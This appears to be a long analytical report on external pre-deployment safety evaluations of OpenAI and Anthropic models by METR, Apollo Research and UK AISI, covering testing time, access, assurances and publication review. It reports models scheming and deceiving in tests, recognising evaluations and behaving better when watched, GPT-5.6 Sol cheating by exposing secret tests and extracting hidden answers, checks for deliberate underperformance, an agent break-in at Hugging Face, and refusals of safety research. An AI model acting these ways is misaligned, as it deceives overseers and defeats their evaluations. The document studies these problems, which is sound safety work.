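Anonymity let the sources discuss things that METR could not easily have known, such as how much time OpenAI's own staff had and whether the company had kept its promise on fine-tuning. But readers cannot tell how many of the eight sources agreed with the strongest statements, or which models they had tested for "just days". The story also looked better confirmed than it was, because Windows Central, The Decoder and Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, all repeated the Financial Times's report without adding new sources.

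METR's note is easier to check than an anonymous quotation in the Financial Times, because OpenAI published the number of days. METR could also object when someone misread the note, which led to the correction. Nobody outside the newspaper can check an anonymous quotation or correct a misreading of it.

Few people notice a remark in a methods note. In its summary of METR's report, OpenAI mentions the 15 days and that tests of a fully trained model allow only "limited safety assurances", but leaves out METR's description of the time as relatively short, so someone reading only the system card would not know that METR had any reservation about the schedule. TechCrunch noticed the remark but took it to mean more than METR intended. The remark would have been harder to overlook or misread if METR had stated how many more days it had wanted and what it would have done with them.

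METR's mild tone might reflect its need to be invited back. It could equally reflect a better experience, since METR had at least two weeks while other testers expected less than one. Its strongest criticism, that testing before release is not enough by itself, repeated its argument from January. That criticism applies to every AI company, so it is easier for an evaluator to make than a complaint that one company allowed too little time.

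After o3, OpenAI invited METR back to test GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists METR's time horizon test among the outside evaluations of that model.

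## OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after o3. METR had about as much time to test GPT-5 as it had for o3, but OpenAI told METR more about the new model and let it read some of the model's reasoning traces. METR's remark about o3 may or may not have influenced this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts METR's testing time at three weeks. The blogger miclchen compiled *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model and spot-checked it. According to this list, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and had preliminary results on 1 August. Lucas Sato of METR has also mentioned an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

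Those dates cover 17 working days, three short of the EU code's 20. METR would have reached 20 if it kept its access until the release, but miclchen found no public information on whether it did. The same list quotes METR's report that it had "only three weeks" for its work on o3, so OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 was probably a count of working days. Charnock and colleagues mention longer testing among the recent improvements in access, which is true compared with the seven days METR had for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but not compared with o3.

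METR was nevertheless much happier with the GPT-5 evaluation. Its *Progress Report* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward" and credits two new methods: using AI to review the model's reasoning, and getting OpenAI's written answers to a list of questions.

METR had looked for deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, and with GPT-5 it could also look in the reasoning traces from some of its tests. According to OpenAI, METR screened 789 runs with a monitor based on o4-mini and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. Staff who read traces found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of test. In one run it correctly identified the METR task it was working on. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could fake poor results, but that doing so consistently without being caught was probably well beyond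 GPT-5.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to sabotage AI development, or to survive on its own by acquiring money and computers and avoiding shutdown. It expected this to stay true through further development, up to another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

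METR also repeated its point from January that testing just before release comes late. If it had found serious risks, the best time to take precautions would have passed before it received access.

### The developer assurances checklist

METR can measure how well a model performs, but it cannot observe how OpenAI trained it. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning traces, for example, clean traces would mean very little. METR therefore listed the assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI about each of them. It did this again in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long coding jobs, and METR published this summary of the answers:

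| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed |
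| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety, security or evidence gathering at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight |
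| METR's assumptions about the next six months of progress were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true. It could hardly have checked most of them by running the model. To confirm how OpenAI trained the model, for example, METR would have needed to inspect training records or question the staff involved. Its conclusion that the model was low-risk therefore depended partly on whether OpenAI was honest and whether the people who answered knew enough. On the scale by Charnock and colleagues, yes-or-no statements about a company's own tests are the lowest level of information.

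Words like "direct", "critical" and "drastically" also allow a truthful answer to omit something an evaluator would want to know. In the example published in August, no techniques or tools were known to improve GPT-5's performance drastically. In November, OpenAI said it had shared any that were known, which leaves open whether it knew of any. METR saw more detail than it published, so it may have cleared up some of this in private.

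OpenAI's answers were useful even though they were unverified. They committed the company to specific claims, and METR published a summary that any OpenAI employee could read, so someone who knew a claim was false could object. According to OpenAI, METR believed the background information on GPT-5 had made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release tests.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

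METR and OpenAI both give two weeks as the length of the November evaluation. METR also published the dates, which show how much of that time it spent on versions or results it could not fully use:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gets access to that checkpoint's reasoning traces and sends OpenAI the assurances checklist |
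| Friday 7 | METR receives a later checkpoint, also with reasoning traces |
| Monday 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist |
| Tuesday 11 | METR learns that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
| Wednesday 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests |
| Friday 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

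METR received the bug warning two days before it sent the draft, with one full working day, Thursday 13 November, in between. The re-run therefore had to fit into about a fifth of the ten days between first access and the draft, or a seventh of the nominal two weeks.

METR may have continued testing after it sent the draft. It did not say that it had all the new results by 14 November, and it published the report on 19 November, so the re-run could have taken up to a week. If so, OpenAI would have reviewed a draft with some numbers missing or provisional.

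METR could re-run its tasks this quickly because they are mostly automated. The slower manual work relied more on the early checkpoint. The check that found seven faulty tasks, for example, used runs by an earlier version. METR also set two programming projects that it thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each, and marked the results by hand. The early checkpoint attempted each project three times and the final model twice, and all ten attempts failed.

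METR's check for deliberate underperformance also relied on limited evidence. Of the 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, 31 came from the tasks used to estimate the time horizon, and 11 of those 31 came from the early checkpoint. All 31 were from AI research tasks in RE-Bench. METR had no visible reasoning from the 90 tasks in its largest set, which covers software, cybersecurity and general reasoning.

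OpenAI provided the traces without "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the company keeps no copy of what a tester sends. This may have been an obstacle, because it gives an evaluator a reason to hold back private tasks, which could end up in a later model's training data. METR did not say whether this influenced its choice of tasks.

METR did not blame the late warning for any of these gaps. Some might have remained even if the warning had come earlier, since two weeks was already less time than METR had been given for GPT-5.

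OpenAI gave a simpler account in its system card. It said METR's work "spanned 2 weeks" and was done on the "locked checkpoint", meaning the final version. OpenAI did not mention the possible bug in its summary. Someone who read only the card could reasonably think METR had tested the final model for two weeks, when it had that version for only seven days before sending its draft.

### A feature that outside testers barely tried

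GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a new feature called compaction, which lets a model continue a long job after filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Testers need a suitable scaffold to use it. METR tried a simple one and found that it probably did worse than its usual scaffold. But for technical reasons METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, and it had put much less work into the simple one.

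Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, had a scaffold for compaction but, according to OpenAI, could not experiment much with it "in the time given". Irregular found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similar to GPT-5 at hacking, or slightly worse. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

In its own tests, by contrast, OpenAI found the model significantly better at hacking than earlier models, largely because of compaction. It let the model use up to ten context windows. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model passed four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI and Irregular used different challenges, so compaction may not explain all of the difference between their results. Apollo found that compaction helped only slightly on average in its own tests and sometimes made results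 worse. Still, a tester with too little time to learn how a model works best is likely to underestimate it, as METR nearly did with o1-preview.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group seems to have recognised the problem. Among other things, it recommended that the company's leaders keep making sure outside testers could draw out the full abilities of OpenAI's models.

### How METR got to an upper bound

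METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). This was a modest improvement on GPT-5, and later models have far exceeded it. METR had refused to treat its 2024 results for o1-preview and o1 as upper bounds, but in 2025 it gave a rough upper bound for models OpenAI had not yet built.

METR extrapolated from its past measurements. It repeatedly resampled them to get many plausible values for the new model's time horizon and for how quickly OpenAI's models were improving. It projected each combination forward, moving the starting date back by 60 days in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. It then took a value higher than 97.5% of the projections, which was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable variations of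 the method would give results below 20 hours.

Finally, METR argued that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still be too weak to pose the dangers it was considering. Such a model would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours. METR had also found that models usually did worse in messy real situations than in its tests. It concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to create a risk of AI takeover through these routes in the next six months if progress stayed on trend, though it could not rule out a sudden breakthrough.

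A rushed measurement can still support this kind of argument if the safety margin is large. METR tested the margin by counting all successful cheating as success and removing the seven faulty tasks. The time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. An error from the hurried re-run would probably have had to shift the estimate by more than this to change the conclusion. However, the interval for this more generous estimate extended to 17.4 hours, close to METR's 20-hour limit even before any further progress.

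Outsiders also cannot check the whole argument. METR chose the 60-day adjustment before OpenAI told it anything about the subject, but became more confident in its 20-hour limit after seeing confidential information. It did not assess whether people could misuse the model to make weapons, or whether the model's goals matched its developers' intentions.

### OpenAI's approval of the reports

METR did the November evaluation under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report before publication. Protecting trade secrets is a clearer reason for legal review than for review by the communications team, which is also responsible for the company's image.

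On the day METR published, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing any research based on their work. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including outputs from unreleased checkpoints and whatever the tester produced by using them. A tester could therefore need permission to publish a score from an early checkpoint even after the final model was on sale. The contract terms are also confidential. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may have differed.

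OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR described a narrower informal understanding that covered only confidential material. The difference could matter if, for instance, an evaluator and a company disagreed about whether a model failed a task because of a faulty tool, since the company could call its objection a factual correction.

METR said that no such dispute affected the conclusions or tone of the November report. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on access that had become public. Sato gave a similar account of the GPT-5 report and listed its redactions: details of the assurances checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about the interim report of 1 August.

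A third METR report from 2025 provides the best evidence that OpenAI's review could affect content. OpenAI had asked METR to review its tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR rated six of the 17 as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The exception was a request for clear criteria for when a model reaches the "high" danger level. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

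METR originally cited differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version when discussing this request. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers unpublished drafts confidential, and METR did. METR disclosed the edit in a footnote and said its conclusions had not changed. The edit fitted OpenAI's stated purpose of protecting confidential material, but it removed evidence from METR's most important remaining criticism, and readers cannot judge how much that evidence would have strengthened it.

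METR defends these arrangements as a pilot. It argues that companies should be able to share technical details with outsiders without making them public, and that checking a report for accidental disclosures is reasonable. It also argues that a formal oversight relationship would add friction while both sides are still working out what an outside evaluation should contain. METR got information under these terms that it had not had before. But it warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions.

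A company that can block a report can influence it without using that power, because the evaluator may soften the draft in advance. METR's assurance that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions covers only what happened after METR submitted the draft. OpenAI also had little reason to object, because METR had found low risk in both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. How OpenAI handled two favourable reports is weak evidence of how it would handle one that advised against a release.

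However, METR published information that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, such as the late bug warning, METR's failure to verify OpenAI's assurances, and its complaint about the danger thresholds. OpenAI evidently did not insist on a flattering report. METR's defence is convincing for a pilot meant mainly to learn how to evaluate models, especially since METR was open about the terms. It would be much less convincing if OpenAI or a government relied on such a report as independent proof that a model was safe.

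Other arrangements suggest that an evaluator can protect a company's secrets while the company has less control. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models that October, Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. OpenAI later took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" over the earlier arrangements, though OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

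## Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute on their own tests

Apollo and the government institutes have tested many of the same models as METR and have also commented on their testing time and access. METR mainly measures what a model can do, while Apollo and UK AISI also test what it will do, such as whether it will deceive the people it works for. Such tests have an extra difficulty, because a model that recognises one can pass by behaving well until it is over.

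### The institutes' joint tests in 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They mentioned "a limited period of access" but did not say how many days they had. Staff ran practice tasks, checked the results for faults, adjusted their prompts and software, then ran the full tests. They were still correcting a few bugs when they reviewed the final results.

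The institutes expected users to find ways the tests had missed to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. They wrote that a longer test with more resources could support firmer conclusions, and they planned more extensive tests after the release.

The version of OpenAI's o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their scaffold and ran the full tests, but some problems remained, so they made more repairs and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the best older model. METR had similar trouble with an early checkpoint of o1, so the low score may reflect the test version more than the model OpenAI sold.

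OpenAI's system card, reposted in *OpenAI 放大招 12天第一项论文*, mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results. The institutes had shown OpenAI their initial findings before the release. NIST published the results on 18 December, 13 days after the release, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes called their findings "preliminary" and again mentioned limited time and finite resources.

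The caveats in the two technical reports are worded almost identically, although one test went much worse than the other. Readers cannot tell from them how much time the institutes had for testing or how much to discount each result.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Apollo tested o1 that December too, along with five other models. According to Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*, all six schemed in its tests, and o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. A finding like this doesn't need a long testing window, because a few clear cases are enough to show that a model can deceive people. Even a long run of honest answers wouldn't prove that it never will.

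In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, partly to reduce the risk of blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo judged that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it wrote that in situations where deception was useful, the model schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic should not deploy this version, whether inside the company or outside it.

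Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it released Opus 4 in May. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as explaining that Apollo's findings largely matched its own. Anthropic believed that most of the scheming, though not all, came from a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its test. The model followed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts.

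This explanation is plausible, since most of Apollo's tests used system prompts. Apollo could have checked it by running the repaired model in the same scenarios. If the fault caused most of the scheming, the repaired model should have schemed much less. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. The commenter thought the system card was good overall, and that companies which neither admit such risks nor guard against them were far worse.

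Repeating the tests would probably have been quick, because Apollo already had the scenarios. It might also have revealed something new. Testers can miss subtler problems when a fault is this obvious, because they blame it for everything odd the model does.

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic invited Apollo back for later models. Apollo received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no "egregious misalignment", but the model very often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo did not believe it could learn much more "without substantial further experiments". Because developing them "would have taken a significant amount of time", it decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage". Apollo added that nobody should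 treat its testing as a sign that the model was aligned, or that it was not.

The main obstacle was therefore evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, and Apollo needed time to get around it. Apollo did not mention a deadline or accuse Anthropic of allowing too few days, but the schedule was certainly tight. The first checkpoint arrived on a Saturday, and Anthropic was already correcting the published system card on Friday 6 February, so Apollo had at most ten working days before the release. It might have declined even with twice as long, depending on how much work the new experiments needed.

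A made-up example shows why a clean result would have been such weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously deceptive, and an honest model always passes the test. If a deceptive model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass cuts the evaluator's estimate to about 2%. If a deceptive model would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test, a pass cuts the estimate only to about 9%. Running the same scenarios for another month would hardly change this. The evaluator needs scenarios the model doesn't recognise as tests, or a way to stop it from recognising them.

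In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in some experimental models. He also reported that models covertly misbehaved more when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

Anthropic studied test awareness in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test and observing how its behaviour changed. Outside testers rarely have the access needed to do this. Anthropic concluded that test awareness might be making the model look modestly better behaved than it would be in real use, but that it would still behave substantially better than the older Opus 4.1. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that external evaluators also need this kind of "white-box" access.

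A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, complained that Anthropic had treated Apollo's failure to reach a result as a procedural footnote rather than an alarm. Calling it a footnote is unfair, because the statement has its own section in the system card. But the card's abstract calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" without mentioning that an outside evaluator had declined to judge.

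Anthropic acknowledged that, "under time pressure", it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could use that role to distort the tests. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that staff working to tight deadlines might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

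### What UK AISI did in three days

UK AISI tested the same model and did publish a result. It wrote that its testing of an early version "took place over 3 working days", compared with 20 in the EU code. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

UK AISI ran a narrow test of whether Opus 4.6 would try to sabotage AI safety research if it worked inside an AI company. It found no case of this. The model also refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, down from about 60% for two earlier Claude models.

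UK AISI's figures on evaluation awareness look at first like the opposite of Apollo's:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being in a test, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test conversation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

In UK AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested, but when asked, it recognised the tests much better than its predecessors did. Apollo used different scenarios, which may have been easier to recognise as tests. UK AISI's results are in one way more worrying than Apollo's, because discarding every run in which the model mentioned a test would remove only a small share of the runs it could have recognised. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not be thinking about it otherwise.

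UK AISI acknowledged that the model might sabotage research only very rarely or when sure of escaping notice, that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and that the institute had tried a limited number of scenarios. The institute didn't list the three days as a limitation, although more time would at least have let it try more scenarios. More time would help less with detecting rare behaviour. An evaluator who sees no sabotage in 300 runs can rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, and a company may run a model millions of times.

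CAISI, the American institute, also tested Opus 4.6, covering biology and hacking. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the American policy institute IAPS, describes CAISI, Apollo and METR as lacking the time and access for rigorous tests.

Anthropic released a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times story summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was a first for a major model and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on companies volunteering their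 models "has no teeth".

### Apollo's case against testing the final checkpoint

By July 2026, Apollo had begun to argue that evaluators were asking for the wrong thing. That month, Hobbhahn told a reporter, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Apollo Research set out the case on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

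Apollo gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is insufficient. The first is METR's point from January 2025 that a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo's examples are a model that runs copies of itself without permission or tampers with the training of its successor. The second is that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which an evaluator can't discover by questioning the model. The third is evaluation awareness. Apollo's main example of why such testing is insufficient is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught it because it arose much earlier in development.

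If Apollo is right, adding a week to the end of the schedule would not address the first two problems. Apollo instead wants outsiders to examine the training itself. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post by an Apollo researcher, proposes reviewing intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This might reveal scheming that a final test would miss, since an earlier version of the model may be worse at recognising tests or hiding its intentions.

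Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Late testing would help with some of them more than others:

| Claim | What a late test of the model can show | What else an outsider would need |
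|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Very little | Training tasks, reward signals and earlier checkpoints |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards it | A good deal, if the model does not recognise the tests | Time to design new tests, and perhaps access to the model's internals |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | Nothing directly | Records of how the company used the model |
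| Monitors would notice subversive reasoning | Something, if the evaluator can read the reasoning traces | The company's own monitors and what they missed |

The argument is strong for the first and third claims, but Apollo's experience shows that extra days can matter for the second. In February, Apollo wanted time to develop better experiments.

Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. Developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider can, a weakness in the proposal that Apollo partly acknowledges. Apollo argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which one outside group could develop by working with several companies. Apollo would examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. This would protect trade secrets, but readers would have to trust Apollo much as METR had to trust OpenAI's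 answers about GPT-5.

### What a late test can still catch

Some harms begin at release, because criminals who want help with a cyber-attack and people looking for ways around a model's safeguards usually have to wait until it is on sale. Companies can strengthen filters quickly without retraining the model. Anthropic said in September 2025 that findings from government testers had led it to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Those testers had received versions from several stages of development, so a company can combine early and late testing.

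A late test is also the only way to check the version people will use. Apollo tested Opus 4 early enough for Anthropic to fix the fault it found, but only a test of the finished model could show whether the fix worked. Testing only earlier versions would also have missed the late jump in o1-preview's hacking scores.

Testing also doesn't need to stop at release. UK AISI suggests testing whenever the risk may have changed: when a model beats the previous best during training, when a company adds tools such as web search, or when outsiders develop better software for running agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds.

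Evaluators sometimes lack money. One told Axios that responsible testing with serious, unpublished software flaws would mean paying $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Caveats, refusals and requests for more access

UK AISI published a result from a three-day test, with several caveats. Anthropic used it to support its own conclusions, writing in the system card that UK AISI's findings "largely corroborate" its analysis. Apollo declined to give a result, so Anthropic could not use its work that way and wrote in the same system card that the testing "did not yield conclusive results".

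If UK AISI had refused, the public would not have seen its comparisons with older models, which are useful despite the short test. Apollo did refuse, but it limited the loss of information by describing what it had seen, including the lack of egregious misalignment. As far as the dates show, its refusal did not delay the release.

Whether an evaluator should publish a result or withhold its verdict depends on whether a dangerous model would have produced a different result. UK AISI was right to publish its refusal rates, since a model has little obvious reason to fake them and anyone can compare them with the next model's. UK AISI's failure to find sabotage deserves much less weight, for the reason Apollo gave. When a safe model and a deceptive one would both probably pass, withholding a verdict is better than publishing a pass with a caveat that readers may overlook.

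Of these responses, only asking for different access could remove the cause of the problem, but the company still decides how much access to give. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Less than three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work.

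## METR's short tests and the Hugging Face inquiry in 2026

Between June and September 2026, METR published summaries of four pre-deployment evaluations, three of Anthropic models and one of an OpenAI model. By then METR was mainly asking whether a model could take over AI research and development (AI R&D) from people. A company whose models did its research might improve them faster than anyone could check them. Some of METR's access was much better than in 2024, but the best models were now solving some of its hardest tasks.

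### Claude Mythos 5

To save time, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of which involved R&D. Running only the hardest tasks can quickly give an upper bound on a model's abilities. If the model fails nearly all of them, its abilities lie below that level, and the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly where.

The shortcut didn't work because Mythos 5 was too capable. It generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR could not set an upper bound, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

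METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information. METR judged that it probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. The results fit the existing trend in AI progress, as did a small amount of additional evidence that Anthropic shared.

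METR did not say how many days it had to test the model. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need "more time, evaluations, and information from the model developer". Anthropic could have supplied the time and the information, but METR would have had to build the evaluations.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Seventeen days later, METR published its summary on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, the raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It had also provided updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report and a guide for outside testers on setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Such a guide might have saved METR days in 2024, when METR didn't know how OpenAI had trained o1 to call tools.

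METR could not get a reliable score because the model cheated too much. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

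| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of working time. Such differences can arise from how an evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails the remaining three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a 50% cut-off, tasks of this length would be above, at or below the model's time horizon, respectively.

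Running the ten tasks again would make each of the three percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which one to use, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly.

With more time, METR staff might have reworded the instructions, closed the loopholes and tested again, since METR thought that its prompts and the wording of its tasks could affect how often a model cheats. But a model this good at finding loopholes might well have found new ones. METR did not blame the schedule for the unreliable score.

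METR called none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D. It did not think the model could fully automate AI R&D or that it met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, makes the stronger claim that the model was below even the lower "high" threshold, which METR did not address in its summary.

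METR found the cheating partly reassuring. OpenAI had noticed and reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so METR thought the company would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a finding by Apollo that might complicate this. GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or have recognised them without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to do in UK AISI's tests.

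According to METR, a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether models are just getting better at evading a company's monitoring. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which another month of sending prompts from outside would not provide.

### Ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5

Unlike UK AISI, METR was able to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access, including to the model's reasoning. That is half the time set out in the EU's code of practice, and less than METR had for o3 or GPT-5.

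METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who worked on AI R&D intelligence. It also used what it knew about earlier models and trends. METR ran only a few tests of its own.

One of them, Sunlight, measures how well an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Another tests reasoning with a set of conceptual arguments. A third, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A speed contest has an advantage over a pass-or-fail task because a better model can keep improving its score after others have succeeded.

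Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment that the model's effect on internal AI R&D was in line with current trends. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR based its findings largely on information from Anthropic. If Anthropic had made a mistake in its benchmark scores or left out an important result, METR might have reached the same wrong conclusion. METR had some chance of noticing a large error through its own tests and the interview.

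Around this time, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, METR published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5. METR again had 10 business days for testing and used five tasks, including the speedrun and the conceptual arguments. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but the second is about Anthropic's recent history, so an outsider needs the company's records or staff to answer it.

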